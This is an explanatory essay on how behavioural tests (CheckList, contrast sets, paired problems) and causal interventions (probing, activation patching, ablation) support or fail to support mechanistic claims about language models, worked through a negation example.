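# Behavioural Tests and Causal Interventions as Evidence for Mechanistic Claims about Language Models

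## What is being claimed, and what kinds of evidence there are

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and predicts what text comes next. Researchers have two ways of finding out how such a network arrives at its output. In a behavioural test, also called a black-box test, they use only inputs and outputs. They pick sentences, run the model and score the answers. In a causal intervention, or white-box test, they change some of the numbers the model computes along the way and measure how the output changes. Both can be evidence for a mechanistic claim, a claim about which internal parts or variables produce a behaviour, and how. Most such claims come from the research field of interpretability.

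Take a model that labels restaurant reviews as positive or negative. Given "I didn't love the food", it answers "negative". Someone who has studied the model says that a few of its attention heads, which are small components inside the network, carry out the negation. The example is invented and the heads are hypothetical, but plenty of published findings have this form. At least five claims hide in it:

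- The model gets negation right, in this sentence and in others like it.
- Its answer depends on the word "didn't".
- An observer can tell from the model's internal numbers whether the sentence contains a negation.
- Changing the output of those heads changes the answer.
- Those heads compute negation and do little else.

Any of the first four can be true while the last is false, and writers easily mistake one for another. A model that answered "negative" to everything would label this sentence correctly. A model might also react to "didn't" because the word is more common in complaints than in praise, and not because it signals negation. In *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024) raise the same worry about a model that refuses a request, since the refusal may come from a concept of toxicity or from something that tends to accompany toxic text, such as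 the mention of a demographic group. They expect the toxicity explanation to hold up much better on new inputs.

### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words ("didn't" may become two). For every token it keeps a long list of numbers, a vector, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. A layer does not replace the vector it receives. As van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, set out, it computes something from the vector and adds the result back in:

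hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + Fₗ(hₗ₋₁)

Here hₗ is the vector after layer l, and Fₗ is that layer's computation. The running sum is called the residual stream. After the last layer, it equals the starting vector plus everything the layers have added, so an experimenter can ask what one component contributed, and can remove or replace that contribution.

Each layer has several attention heads and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block, also called a feed-forward block. An attention head brings a weighted mixture of information from earlier token positions to the current one. The MLP block processes each position separately. The numbers these components produce during a run are the model's activations. Activations change with the input, while the model's weights stay fixed after training. A neuron is a single entry in an activation vector.

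The model gives its answer at the end of the text, several tokens after "didn't", and only attention moves information between positions. If "didn't" affects the answer, some heads must carry information about it forward, so a search for heads that matter is almost certain to find some. The interesting parts of the negation claim are that a *few* heads suffice and that they *compute* the negation. They might instead only carry the word to a later position, where an MLP block reverses the sentiment.

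Researchers call a set of components like these heads a circuit. Van Duijn and colleagues define circuits as minimal subgraphs of the network that are both necessary for a function (removing them destroys it) and sufficient for it (they reproduce it alone). Under that definition, nobody can call the heads a circuit until experiments have shown that they meet these conditions. It is safer to use a weaker definition, in which a circuit is a subset of a model's components that someone claims is responsible for a behaviour, with necessity and sufficiency still to be shown.

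"Mechanism" is also used loosely. According to Mueller and colleagues, a mechanism in the causality literature is a causal chain from a cause to an effect, and the nodes in between are mediators. Interpretability researchers often mean only that they are reverse-engineering a network. In the strict sense, the mechanism would be the whole route from "didn't" through the heads to "negative", so someone who names a few heads has named only candidate mediators.

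### Association, intervention, counterfactual

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorted causal questions into three rungs of a ladder. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) sums them up as seeing (what a symptom indicates about a disease), doing (whether an aspirin will cure a headache) and imagining (what would have happened had one acted differently). Evidence from a lower rung does not in general settle a question on a higher one. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) recounts a 2022 proof by Bareinboim and colleagues that, for almost all causal models, observational data do not settle questions on the higher rungs.

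In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) apply the ladder to interpretability. Their running example is refusal, and its limits apply to negation with little change.

On the rung of association, the researcher observes activations without changing them and tests whether an activation h helps to predict an output or a property y, that is, whether p(y | h) differs from p(y). A common tool is the probe, a simple classifier trained on activations to detect some property. If a probe can tell negated sentences from plain ones by the activations at layer 12, the researcher may say that negation is decodable from layer 12. It does not follow that the model computes negation there, or uses the information at all. Joshi and colleagues cite an example from BERT, an older language model. Probes predicted parts of speech from its activations with over 97% accuracy, but when Elazar and colleagues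 (2021) removed the information that such probes exploit, BERT's ability to predict words hardly suffered. Hewitt and Liang (2019) had already found that similar probes could also learn randomly assigned labels, so a high score may partly reflect what the probe has memorised.

At the intervention rung, the researcher sets h to another value, h′, and lets the rest of the computation run. The notation p(y | do(h := h′)) distinguishes this from merely observing h′. If changing the heads turns "negative" into "positive", the researcher can claim that intervening on these heads changes the answer under the conditions tested. The result does not establish that these heads are *the* negation mechanism, or that the effect will hold for other kinds of sentences.

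Joshi and colleagues rightly count edits to the prompt as interventions, alongside edits to the model's internals. A tester who changes "I didn't love the food" to "I did love the food" and compares the two answers has run an experiment on the input. This purely behavioural test can support the causal claim that the answer depends on "didn't", but it doesn't show how the word takes effect inside the model. The distinction between black-box and white-box tests is therefore separate from the distinction between association and intervention.

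A small transformer called Othello-GPT shows how the kinds of evidence can build on each other. It was trained only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello and was never shown the board. As van Duijn and colleagues describe it, the model predicted legal moves, which is behavioural evidence. Probes could recover the state of the board from its activations, which is an association. When the researchers edited the board state in the activations, the model predicted moves that were legal on the edited board but not on the real one. This result made it hard to maintain that the model did not use the decoded board state. However, the network was tiny and the task narrow, and evidence this complete is still rare.

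A counterfactual question, on the top rung, is about one particular run. For example, if a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", we can ask what it would have output if layer 5 had held the activations that it holds for "The Colosseum is in". In Pearl's three-step method for answering such questions, the researcher infers the background factors that shaped the observed run, sets the variable to its new value, and works out the result with those factors held fixed. Joshi and colleagues argue that activation patching, which copies an activation from one run into another, performs only the second step, and they count it as intervention.

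That seems too strict in one respect. A doctor can't see a patient's background factors, but in a transformer that runs without random sampling, the prompt and the weights determine everything, so rerunning the same prompt with one activation changed gives exactly the output the model would have produced with that change. Joshi and colleagues' own list of open questions includes when patching coincides with a true counterfactual.

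It is harder to match activations to the variable in the claim. "Had the heads not registered the negation" does not specify activation values, so researchers have to justify the values they use to represent it. Work on Othello-GPT shows that the obvious choice of variable can fail. Simple linear probes failed when the board's squares were coded as black or white, as a human would naturally code them. Nanda and colleagues later found that linear probes and edits worked, but only once they coded each square as "mine" or "yours".

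In the negation example, the score on a set of negated reviews and the probe result are both evidence of association. The effect of the word "didn't" is measured by intervening on the input, and the effect of the heads by intervening on the activations. The claim "Those heads compute negation" goes beyond all four results, because it is also about which variable the heads carry and what would have happened without it.

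### Where wording outruns method

Joshi and colleagues also tried to measure how often the wording of published claims goes beyond what the method supports. They collected 186 claims from 50 papers on model internals and scored the method and the wording of each by rung: association, intervention or counterfactual. They counted phrases such as "is decodable from" as association, "mediates" and "is sufficient for" as intervention, and "encodes", "computes" and "the circuit" as counterfactual. They excluded one claim as purely conceptual. Of the other 185, 86 showed no gap, 76 were worded one rung too high and 23 two rungs too high, so 53.5% could be read as claiming more than the method supported. Papers on circuit discovery had the highest average rate, at 64%. The rate was no higher in abstracts than in the rest of the text, which counts against the idea that lack of space explains the stronger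 wording.

The exact percentage deserves little weight. A language model, Claude Opus 4.5, did the original coding under human oversight, and a panel of seven models, including Opus 4.5, then repeated it. The seven agreed only moderately on the rung of each claim's wording (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.56, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), short of the 0.6 the team had set in advance. The share of claims with a gap ranged from 34% to 66%, depending on which model did the coding. Hedges also made no difference under the codebook, so "may encode" scored the same as "encodes". If phrases that may be mere convention are not counted as gaps, the overall figure falls from 53.5% to 47%.

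A more awkward problem is that the paper classifies the word "encodes" inconsistently. Its codebook places the word on the top rung, but its checklist for authors puts "X encodes Y" under association. A reader who follows the checklist would see no gap between claim and evidence in some of the claims that the study scored as two rungs too high. Joshi and colleagues do say that their figures measure the risk of misreading, and they ask that nobody cite the figures as evidence that the findings are unreliable.

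Their list of six recurring patterns is more useful than the rate, and it holds whatever the true frequency is. The first three columns below follow Joshi and colleagues, and the last gives wording that the evidence for the negation heads would support.

| Method | Wording that goes too far | Rungs too high | Wording that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a probe on activations | "the model encodes negation" | 2 | "a probe can detect negation at layer 12" |
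| Noting when a feature from a sparse autoencoder is active (a second network that re-expresses activations as a few active features) | "the model represents negation" | 2 | "this feature is active on negated sentences" |
| Inspecting attention weights | "this head performs negation" | 2 | "this head gives high weight to 'didn't'" |
| Activation patching | "this is the circuit for negation" | 1 | "patching these heads changed the answer on the tested sentences" |
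| Steering, i.e. adding a chosen vector to the activations | "this direction controls negation" | 1 | "adding this vector made 'negative' answers more frequent" |
| Ablation, i.e. removing a component's contribution | "these heads are necessary for negation" | 1 | "removing these heads lowered accuracy on negated sentences" |

### Two senses of "specific"

Supporting the last part of the claim about the heads, that they "do little else", takes more interventions rather than a different kind of evidence. These interventions need comparisons that the original experiment left out. Two different comparisons are involved, and people tend to use the word "specific" for both.

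Variable specificity means that the effect depends on the variable named in the claim rather than on disturbance in general. Suppose an experimenter takes the heads' output from "I loved the food", inserts it into the run on "I didn't love the food", and sees the answer flip to "positive". Before attributing the flip to negation, the experimenter should repeat the test with a donor sentence that is also negated, such as "I didn't enjoy the soup". If the answer flips again, the heads may be sensitive to any foreign input, and the first flip was no evidence about negation in particular. Joshi and colleagues point out that an observed effect can reflect the patching procedure itself, through where the patch came from, how the experimenter injected it, and how strongly.

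Task specificity means that the intervention changes the capability named in the claim and leaves the others as they were. Suppose that removing the heads makes the model misread negated reviews, but also makes it write "the keys to the cabinet is". The heads then also contribute to subject-verb agreement, and "negation heads" is the wrong name for them. There is some reason to expect such overlap, because individual neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts, which van Duijn and colleagues connect to networks representing more features in a vector than it has dimensions. Researchers still need to test each head for overlap.

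An intervention can have either property without the other. For example, patches that flip the answer only when the donor sentence differs in negation may still disrupt the model's verb agreement, and testing on more restaurant reviews would not reveal this. To detect it, the experimenter needs behavioural tests of capabilities the claim doesn't cover. Checklists and contrast sets can serve this purpose in experiments on a model's internals.

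## How to build and score checklists and contrast sets

To test whether the negation heads also affect verb agreement, an experimenter needs separate scores for negation and agreement. A benchmark average provides neither, and it can be high even when a model handles negation badly. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) found this in BERT and its later variant RoBERTa, both fine-tuned to classify film reviews. On validation reviews that contained a negation, their accuracy was 91.5% and 93.9%, respectively. Yet BERT misread 84.8% of sentences like "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't", and RoBERTa misread 30.2% of sentences with neutral words between the negation and the praise.

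### The CheckList matrix

Ribeiro and colleagues proposed CheckList, a remedy that borrows from software testing. The tester draws a table with capabilities as rows and types of test as columns, and writes tests for as many cells as possible. The suggested rows are vocabulary, taxonomy (synonyms, antonyms and categories), robustness to typos and irrelevant changes, named entities, fairness, the order of events, negation, coreference (whom "she" refers to), semantic roles (who did what to whom) and logic. Testers should add rows for their own task.

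A checklist has three columns, one for each type of test. A minimum functionality test is a batch of simple sentences with known answers. In an invariance test, the tester makes a change to the input that should not affect the answer, such as swapping one city for another. In a directional expectation test, the change should shift the answer in a known direction. Invariance and directional tests also work on unlabelled text, since the tester only compares two outputs of the same model.

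Most of the sentences come from templates. "I didn't love the food" is an instance of CheckList's template "I {NEGATION} {POS_VERB} the {THING}". Each slot has a lexicon, a list of words that may fill it. With four negations, five verbs and ten nouns, a program writes all 200 combinations. A language model can generate entries for the lexicons, but a person has to check them. RoBERTa filled the gap in "I really ___ the flight" with "enjoyed", "liked", "loved" and "regret", and "regret" has to be removed from the list of positive verbs.

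For the restaurant-review model, one negation test of each type might look like this:

| Test type | Input | Condition for passing | Result for a model that always answers "negative" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum functionality | "I didn't love the food" and others from the template | The answer is "negative" | Pass |
| Invariance | "I didn't love the food" → "I did not love the food" | The answer stays the same | Pass |
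| Directional expectation | "I loved the food" → "I didn't love the food" | The probability of "positive" falls | Fail |

A model that ignores its input passes two of the three tests, so a tester should mix plain positive sentences into the first test and never rely on invariance alone. The tester also has to choose a tolerance. Ribeiro and colleagues counted an invariance failure only when the answer changed and its probability moved by more than 0.1, so tiny shifts near the borderline didn't count.

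They tried the method on BERT, RoBERTa and the commercial sentiment services that Microsoft, Google and Amazon offered in November 2019. The failure rates below are percentages from those tests and are not evidence about current models.

| Test | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The food is not poor" (positive or neutral) | 18.8 | 54.2 | 29.4 | 13.2 | 2.6 |
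| "This aircraft is not private" (neutral) | 40.4 | 39.6 | 74.2 | 98.4 | 95.4 |
| "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't" (positive or neutral) | 100.0 | 90.4 | 100.0 | 84.8 | 7.2 |
| "I wouldn't say, given it's a Tuesday, that this pilot was great" (negative) | 98.4 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 74.0 | 30.2 |
| Swapping place names (no change) | 7.0 | 20.8 | 14.8 | 7.6 | 6.4 |

The differences within a column are more informative than any single figure. RoBERTa's failure rate on negation is 2.6% or 30.2% depending on where the negation appears, so "RoBERTa handles negation" can't be judged true or false until we specify which sentences it covers. BERT and RoBERTa fail on nearly all the neutral sentences in the second row, probably more because their training data had only positive and negative labels than because of the word "not".

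Ribeiro and colleagues also watched people use the method. The Microsoft team behind one of the tested services spent about five hours on it, devised some 30 tests and found bugs it had not known about, although it already had its own benchmarks for negation. That session had no comparison group. In a second study, 18 people with experience in language processing, split into three groups of six, had two hours to test a model that detects duplicate questions. Nobody in the unaided group tested negation, and the group found an average of 2.2 serious bugs per person, by the participants' own ratings. People who received the list of capabilities found 5.5, and people who received templates as well found 6.2. Most of the gain therefore came from the list, although templates raised the number of cases per test from 5 to 198.

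### Contrast sets

Template sentences are simple and artificial, whereas a contrast set starts from an item in an existing test set, called the pivot, and adds slightly edited versions that usually have a different correct answer. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) proposed the method because datasets have gaps that let models score well by using shortcuts. In SNLI, a dataset that asks whether one sentence follows from another, the words "sleeping", "tv" and "cat" almost never occur in items where the answer is yes. A model can exploit this without understanding either sentence, and more data collected in the same way would probably have the same gap.

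In the formal definition, x is the pivot, y its correct answer, and d a distance between texts. The local decision boundary around x is the set of all texts x′ with d(x, x′) < ε, each paired with its correct answer y′. A contrast set C(x) is a sample from that set, typically with y′ ≠ y. Gardner and colleagues rely on experts to judge which edits are small and still meaningful, rather than computing d.

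A contrast set for the restaurant example could contain four items:

- "I didn't love the food" (negative, the pivot)
- "I did love the food" (positive)
- "I didn't just love the food, I loved the service too" (positive)
- "I didn't expect to love the food, but I did" (positive)

A model that answers "negative" whenever it meets "didn't" gets the first two right and the last two wrong.

Gardner and colleagues recommend that the people who built a dataset also write the edits, since they know best which phenomena it should cover. The editors first list those phenomena, then choose test examples to edit (pivots) and label each edit by the phenomenon it targets, so that errors can later be sorted. Simple rules seldom suffice for making the edits, because a program that can reliably change a text's correct answer must already be able to do the task. The editors also work without testing their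 edits on a model. If they kept the edits that fooled one model, the set would reflect that model's quirks and be a poor basis for comparing it with others. Most edits took one to three minutes each, but those for grammatical parsing took about fifteen.

The score is contrast consistency, the share of sets in which the model gets every item right, including the pivot. For K sets, with ŷₖᵢ the model's answer to item i of set k:

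consistency = (1/K) · Σₖ ∏ᵢ 1[ŷₖᵢ = yₖᵢ]

The bracket is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a single error makes that set's product zero.

Gardner and colleagues built contrast sets for ten datasets and tested a strong model of the time on each. Scores are percentages on each dataset's metric.

| Dataset | Task | Original items | Edited items | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLVR2 | Is a sentence true of two photographs? | 76.4 | 61.1 | 30.1 |
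| IMDb | Sentiment of film reviews | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 |
| MATRES | Which of two events came first? | 73.2 | 63.3 | 40.6 |
| UD English | What does a prepositional phrase attach to? | 64.7 | 46.0 | 17.3 |
| PERSPECTRUM | Is an argument for or against a claim? | 90.3 | 85.7 | 78.8 |
| DROP | Numerical reasoning about a text | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 |
| Quoref | Questions that require coreference | 70.5 | 55.4 | 29.9 |
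| ROPES | Applying a cause and effect to a new situation | 47.7 | 32.5 | 17.6 |
| BoolQ | Yes/no questions about a text | 86.1 | 71.1 | 59.0 |
| MC-TACO | Common sense about time | 38.0 | 14.0 | 8.0 |

Model scores fell by 4.6 to 25.7 points on the edited items. Because the edited items may be harder, members of the team answered original and edited items from four of the datasets, each avoiding items they had written. Human scores fell by 0.4 points on IMDb, 1.2 on PERSPECTRUM, 3.0 on ROPES and 6.8 on Quoref. These results suggest that the models' drops are mostly not due to difficulty, though it may account for a good part of the model's 15.1-point drop on Quoref.

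### From accuracy to consistency

Consistency looks alarmingly low next to accuracy, partly because a model must get every item in a set right for the set to count. Suppose a model gets 90% of items right and each set has four items. If errors are independent, the chance of getting all four right is 0.9⁴ = 0.656, or about 66%.

Errors are rarely independent. With 90% accuracy on sets of four items, consistency can lie anywhere from 60% to 90%. It is 90% if the errors are concentrated so that every set is either entirely right or entirely wrong. If no set contains more than one error, consistency is 60%, because an average of 0.4 errors per set then means that 40% of the sets contain an error.

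Errors cluster when items share a difficulty. If the pivot contains a word the model can't handle, the model may fail on every edit that keeps the word. Errors spread across sets when the edit reverses the correct answer but the model's output stays the same, since the model is then right on one item and wrong on the other. The parser in the UD English row shows this pattern on pairs such as "They demanded talks with local US commanders" and "They demanded talks with great urgency", where "with" attaches to "talks" in the first sentence and "demanded" in the second. If errors were independent, consistency would be about 30% (0.647 × 0.460), but it was 17.3%. This fits Gardner and colleagues' diagnosis that the parser had a fixed bias toward one attachment and made little use of the words after "with". On IMDb the same calculation gives 79%, close to the observed 77.8%.

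Both kinds of dependence appear in CondaQA, a set of questions about passages that contain negations. *Not all Negation Cues are Equal* (Tan and Blanco, 2026) lists earlier results for BERT-large, which answered 46.3% of the questions correctly. If its errors were independent, consistency on pairs would be roughly 21%. Consistency was 44.2% when the edit only paraphrased the passage, 12.4% when the edit removed the negation, and 2.2% across whole groups of passages. *Used, Mentioned, or Condemned?* (2026), on detecting misogyny in mixed Hindi and English, describes the extreme case, in which a model gets exactly one item in each pair right and scores 50% on accuracy and zero on consistency.

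Consistency also depends on set size. A consistency score for sets of four isn't comparable with one for pairs, so a report should give accuracy, consistency and set size together.

### How much a clean pass is worth

Suppose the model makes no mistakes on 500 sentences drawn at random from a template. If its true failure rate on such sentences is p, the chance of 500 successes is (1 − p)⁵⁰⁰, which falls to 5% at p ≈ 0.006. A tester can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 0.6%. For a sample of n sentences with no failures, the bound is about 3/n. A single failure in 500 raises the bound from 0.6% to about 0.95%.

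The bound covers only the distribution that the tester sampled. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) argues more generally that behavioural tests can bound behaviour under the conditions tested but do not measure it outside them. A small template may not need a statistical bound. If it generates only 500 sentences and the model runs without random sampling, testing all of them gives the exact failure rate for that template, but how the model handles negation in real reviews is still unknown.

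Testers also tend to overestimate n. Fifty sentences from each of ten templates make 500 cases, but sentences from one template often succeed or fail together. For generalising to new templates, the sample size is therefore ten, and the ten templates must be roughly a random sample. If the model passes all ten, the 95% upper bound on the share of templates it would fail is 26%.

A perfect score on a contrast set gives no such bound, because hand-written edits are not a random sample. Gardner and colleagues say that contrast sets, like ordinary test sets, have only negative predictive power. A failure shows that the model's answers depart from the correct boundary near the pivot, but a pass can't confirm that they follow it, because nobody can label every nearby text. Ribeiro and colleagues similarly concluded that the commercial services that passed their fairness tests were just not unfair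 enough to fail such simple tests. A pass is even weaker evidence about the mechanism that produces the answers.

### Paired tests on current models

Language models still have trouble with negation. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (Yoon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) is in effect a very large directional test. It pairs questions such as "What is the capital of Spain?" with "What is not the capital of Spain?" and checks whether a model that answered the first correctly changes its answer to the second. Across eight models, the answer stayed the same in 37% to 71% of cases, including 52% for GPT-5.6 Luna and about 40% for Claude Sonnet 5. However, people rarely ask for a city that is not the capital of Spain, so a model that answers "Madrid" may have treated "not" as a mistake. The test doesn't distinguish this from a failure to process the negation.

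Paired tests work better when the edit has a consequence that someone can verify. Yang and Wang (2026) wrote 30 pairs of mechanics problems for *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem*. Each pair has a valid version and a flawed twin in which one changed value or assumption makes the described state impossible. In one pair, a beam rests on a bed that can push it up but not pull it down, and the mechanics imply that its left end lifts by 3.49 mm. The gauge reading agrees in the valid version, but in the flawed twin the gauge shows the end 2.84 mm lower than before. Two independent solvers had to agree on every answer to one part in a million, and a third program checked the flaws in three of the five problem families.

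The models received both versions with the same prompt and were not told that a problem might be flawed. They had to end each answer with "solved" or "cannot solve". A pair counts as a joint success if the model solves the valid version and rejects the flawed one, so joint success is contrast consistency for sets of two.

Models that were better at solving problems were not always better at rejecting flawed ones. On a separate set of 25 valid problems, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 16 and Anthropic's Opus 4.8 solved 19, but GPT-5.5 rejected 28 of the 30 flawed twins and Opus 4.8 only 7. The valid twins were a necessary control. The open-weight model gpt-oss-120b rejected 14 of them, each time on the ground that the calculation was too hard to do by hand, so its 10 rejections of flawed problems do not show that it could spot flaws.

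Evaluators need to read misses as well as count them. Three recent models, Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5, missed 12 flawed twins between them. In 11 of those replies, the model stated the flaw, solved a corrected version of the problem and still reported "solved". These 11 misses are therefore not evidence that the models can't detect the flaw. An engineer who reads the reply would see the correction, but software that reads only the status would not.

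The samples are small. Yang and Wang give a 95% interval of 75% to 98% for a score of 23 out of 25, so scores on the valid problems are not precise enough to rank the seven models that solved 22 or more. Results also varied between runs. Opus 5 rejected 23, 26 and 29 of the flawed twins in three runs, then 12 in another run about a day later with the same prompts. Yang and Wang could not tell whether the provider had changed the model or whether its answers normally vary that much.

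### How these tests go wrong

A template's wording can affect a model's score even when the meaning stays the same. According to *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026), models' accuracy on statements with the same meaning differed greatly depending on whether the statements expressed negation with a prefix such as "un-" or the word "not". In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025), models gave two or more different answers to 15–30% of multiple-choice questions when the researchers paraphrased them. If a model fails on one template, the tester should try the same content in several other wordings before concluding that the model lacks the capability, and should report the results for each template separately.

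Edits often change more than the editor intended. In one of Gardner and colleagues' IMDb examples, "extremely tolerant" becomes "extremely amused" and "quite sick" becomes "quite happy". The pair still works for scoring sentiment, but a model's success on it can't show which phrase the model relied on. Even changing "didn't love" to "did love" adds emphasis as well as removing the negation. Yoon and colleagues screened their pairs with GPT-5.6 Luna, one of the models they tested, and discarded 17% of them. Most of the discarded pairs contained "never", which adds a meaning about time to the original question. Such flaws carry over when an experimenter uses the pairs as inputs for activation patching.

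Some edits fail to change what they should. CEBaB is a collection of restaurant reviews that crowd workers edited to change the opinion of one aspect, such as the food. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (2026) examines 529 of these edits, including 89 after which most human labellers saw no change in the intended opinion. The sample deliberately over-represents these failures, so 89 in 529 is not the normal rate. Language-model judges rejected 84% of the failed edits, but also half of the good ones. Losing that many good edits is reasonable if an editor can write twice as many edits as the test needs.

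In the original 30 pairs of mechanics problems, the edit that made a problem impossible also made its stated load or speed conspicuous, so a model could have rejected the problem just for looking extreme. Yang and Wang (2026) measured this in their follow-up, *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits*, using AUC, the probability that the stated value alone ranks a random flawed problem above a random valid one, where 0.5 is chance level. The AUC for the original pairs was between 0.94 and 1.00. The models probably didn't rely on this cue, since 275 of the 279 rejections by models other than gpt-oss-120b named the actual flaw. For the new study, Yang and Wang drew valid and flawed problems separately, with stated values from the same range, and the AUC fell to between 0.48 and 0.57. Because the new problems were drawn separately, they don't form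 matched pairs, and contrast consistency is undefined for them.

Contamination is harder to detect. Both the CheckList tests and the ten contrast sets have been public since 2020, so current models may have been trained on them. Generating new sentences from a template may not solve this, because a model trained on thousands of instances may have learned the template. Yang and Wang put a canary string, a unique piece of text, in their released files to help show later whether a model was trained on them. They also hold back 76 problems that they have never run on any model. If a model does much better on the released problems than on these, contamination is a likely cause.

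The prompt format can change the result more than the choice of model does. In the first twin study, Yang and Wang replaced the status "cannot solve" with "flawed" and asked for the type of defect and a reason, but did not tell the models to look for defects. The table gives counts out of 30 pairs for three models.

| Model | Status offered | Flawed rejected | Valid solved | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
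| Opus 5 | "cannot solve" | 12 | 28 | 12 |
| Opus 5 | "flawed" | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Opus 4.8 | "cannot solve" | 9 | 24 | 8 |
| Opus 4.8 | "flawed" | 30 | 19 | 19 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | "cannot solve" | 27 | 29 | 26 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | "flawed" | 30 | 25 | 25 |

One field in the answer form raised Opus 5's consistency from 40% to 100%. Sonnet 5.5, by contrast, rejected three more problems and solved four fewer correctly. A test with only flawed problems would have missed the drop in correct solutions.

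The follow-up study compared formats to find the most accurate one. On one set of 20 impossible beams, Opus 5 rejected 3 under the ordinary rule, 10 when the prompt explained more clearly when to decline, and 14 when each requested quantity had its own status. On new problems, giving each quantity its own status had no consistent effect. When asked only whether the stated load or speed could be reached, Opus 5 rejected all 40 new impossible designs and no valid ones. But when asked for a full solution to the same 40, with a single status and the clearer rule, it accepted 21.

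## What behaviour can and cannot show about mechanism

A model can pass every negation test in a checklist while its users have no idea how it handles negation. By a short argument, no behavioural test could ever tell them:

1. Two models can compute their answers in different ways and still give the same output for every input.
2. A behavioural test uses only inputs and outputs.
3. So no behavioural test can tell these two models apart.

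The argument is valid, but it covers only models that agree on every input. Many rival accounts of a model predict different outputs on some inputs, so behaviour can be evidence about mechanism, though people often take the argument to show that it can't.

Suppose one researcher believes that a few attention heads in the restaurant-review model reverse the sentiment of "love". Another believes that those heads only carry "didn't" forward to an MLP block, which does the reversing. Both accounts are compatible with the same label for every possible review, so collecting more reviews won't settle the dispute. More reviews could, however, refute a third researcher's claim that the model outputs "negative" whenever a review contains "didn't". That claim is false if the model outputs "positive" for "I didn't expect to love the food, but I did".

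### Same answers, different circuits

A constructed example is enough to prove the first premise. The preprint *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares two networks of four noisy on/off units. In one network, every unit takes input from the other three. In the other, the units form a chain and each copies the one before it. The experimenter sets an input unit and reads an output unit two time steps later. In both networks the output matches the input with probability 57.8%, whatever state the other units started in, so no number of these trials can distinguish the networks. Recording a single interior unit distinguishes them with odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials.

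Whether behaviour can distinguish the networks depends on what counts as an output. Their outputs match only at a delay of two steps. After one step or three they differ, even if the experimenter moves the chain's output unit to suit the delay. Someone who can choose when to read the output could therefore distinguish the networks by behaviour alone.

The constructed pair doesn't show how often training produces such differences, so He and colleagues also trained 30 small recurrent networks on one task. Each network reads a string of six bits and, after each bit, outputs whether the number of ones so far is odd or even. All 30 reached 100% accuracy. Only 64 such strings exist, so the networks give the same answers on every input of that length, though they might still differ on longer strings.

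To compare mechanisms, the team used interchange interventions. Suppose a network has read 110, which has an even number of ones. The experimenter replaces the activations of some of its six hidden units with those from a donor run on 100, which has an odd number, and the network then reads 010. Without the replacement, it should output "odd", because 110010 contains three ones. If the replaced units carry the running parity, it should output "even", as it would for 100010. The success rate of a set of units is the average chance, over all 512 such combinations of inputs, that the network gives the answer for the donor's digits followed by the remaining digits. The circuit size is the number of units in the smallest set whose success rate exceeds a threshold.

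At a threshold of 90%, the circuit had two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one. Circuit size could also change during training without any change in accuracy.

The team then studied GPT-2 small, a language model with 144 attention heads. They compared OpenAI's original with five versions that another project had trained identically except for the random seed. The task was to continue sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...", where the right answer is the name that appears only once. For each model, they took the 14 most influential heads. For every possible subset of these heads, they replaced the outputs at the last token with those from a donor prompt and recorded how often the model then preferred the donor's answer. All figures except circuit sizes and layers are percentages.

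| Model | Task accuracy | Best single head | Best pair | Best three | Circuit size at 90% | Circuit size at 95% | Layers of the smallest circuit at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's original | 99.6 | 7.2 | 46.6 | 90.5 | 3 | 4 | 7, 8, 8 |
| Seed 21 | 99.2 | 42.3 | 96.3 | 99.7 | 2 | 2 | 8, 10 |
| Seed 49 | 98.9 | 37.5 | 90.7 | 99.2 | 2 | 3 | 8, 10 |
| Seed 81 | 99.7 | 47.7 | 97.5 | 99.9 | 2 | 2 | 8, 10 |
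| Seed 343 | 99.5 | 31.4 | 90.5 | 99.0 | 2 | 3 | 8, 10 |
| Seed 777 | 99.8 | 29.0 | 95.6 | 99.7 | 2 | 2 | 8, 9 |

The five seed models look more alike than their circuit sizes at the 95% threshold suggest. At 90%, all five need two heads. Two of them need a third head at 95%, but only because their best pairs succeed about 91% of the time, compared with 96% or more for the other three models. In four of the five, the pair is one head in layer 8 and one in layer 10. Heads are numbered arbitrarily within a layer, so these four models may have learned much the same thing. OpenAI's original model differs more, but it was also trained with a different recipe.

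Circuit size is a crude description of a mechanism. Two networks might run the same algorithm even if one uses a single head for work that the other divides between two. Models with 98.9% and 99.8% accuracy also do not behave identically, so a finer behavioural test might distinguish them too. I therefore take the GPT-2 results to show only that we cannot infer from accuracy on a task how many heads carry the answer.

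### How much evidence a claim about mechanism needs

He and colleagues also ask how many trials an experimenter needs before endorsing a claim such as "this pair of heads succeeds more than 90% of the time". Some possible mechanisms would make the claim false, and one of them is the hardest to distinguish from the mechanism the network really has. The information distance, written D\*, is the average evidence that one trial provides against this closest rival, provided the experimenter divides the trials among the available experiments in the best way. Let α be the accepted risk of endorsing a false claim. Any procedure that respects this risk, and is sure to endorse the claim eventually if it is true, needs on average at least

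log(1/α) / D\*

trials, where log is the natural logarithm. If D\* is zero, no number of trials is enough. This is the situation with the two four-unit networks at a delay of two steps, since every output is equally probable under both and a trial provides no evidence either way.

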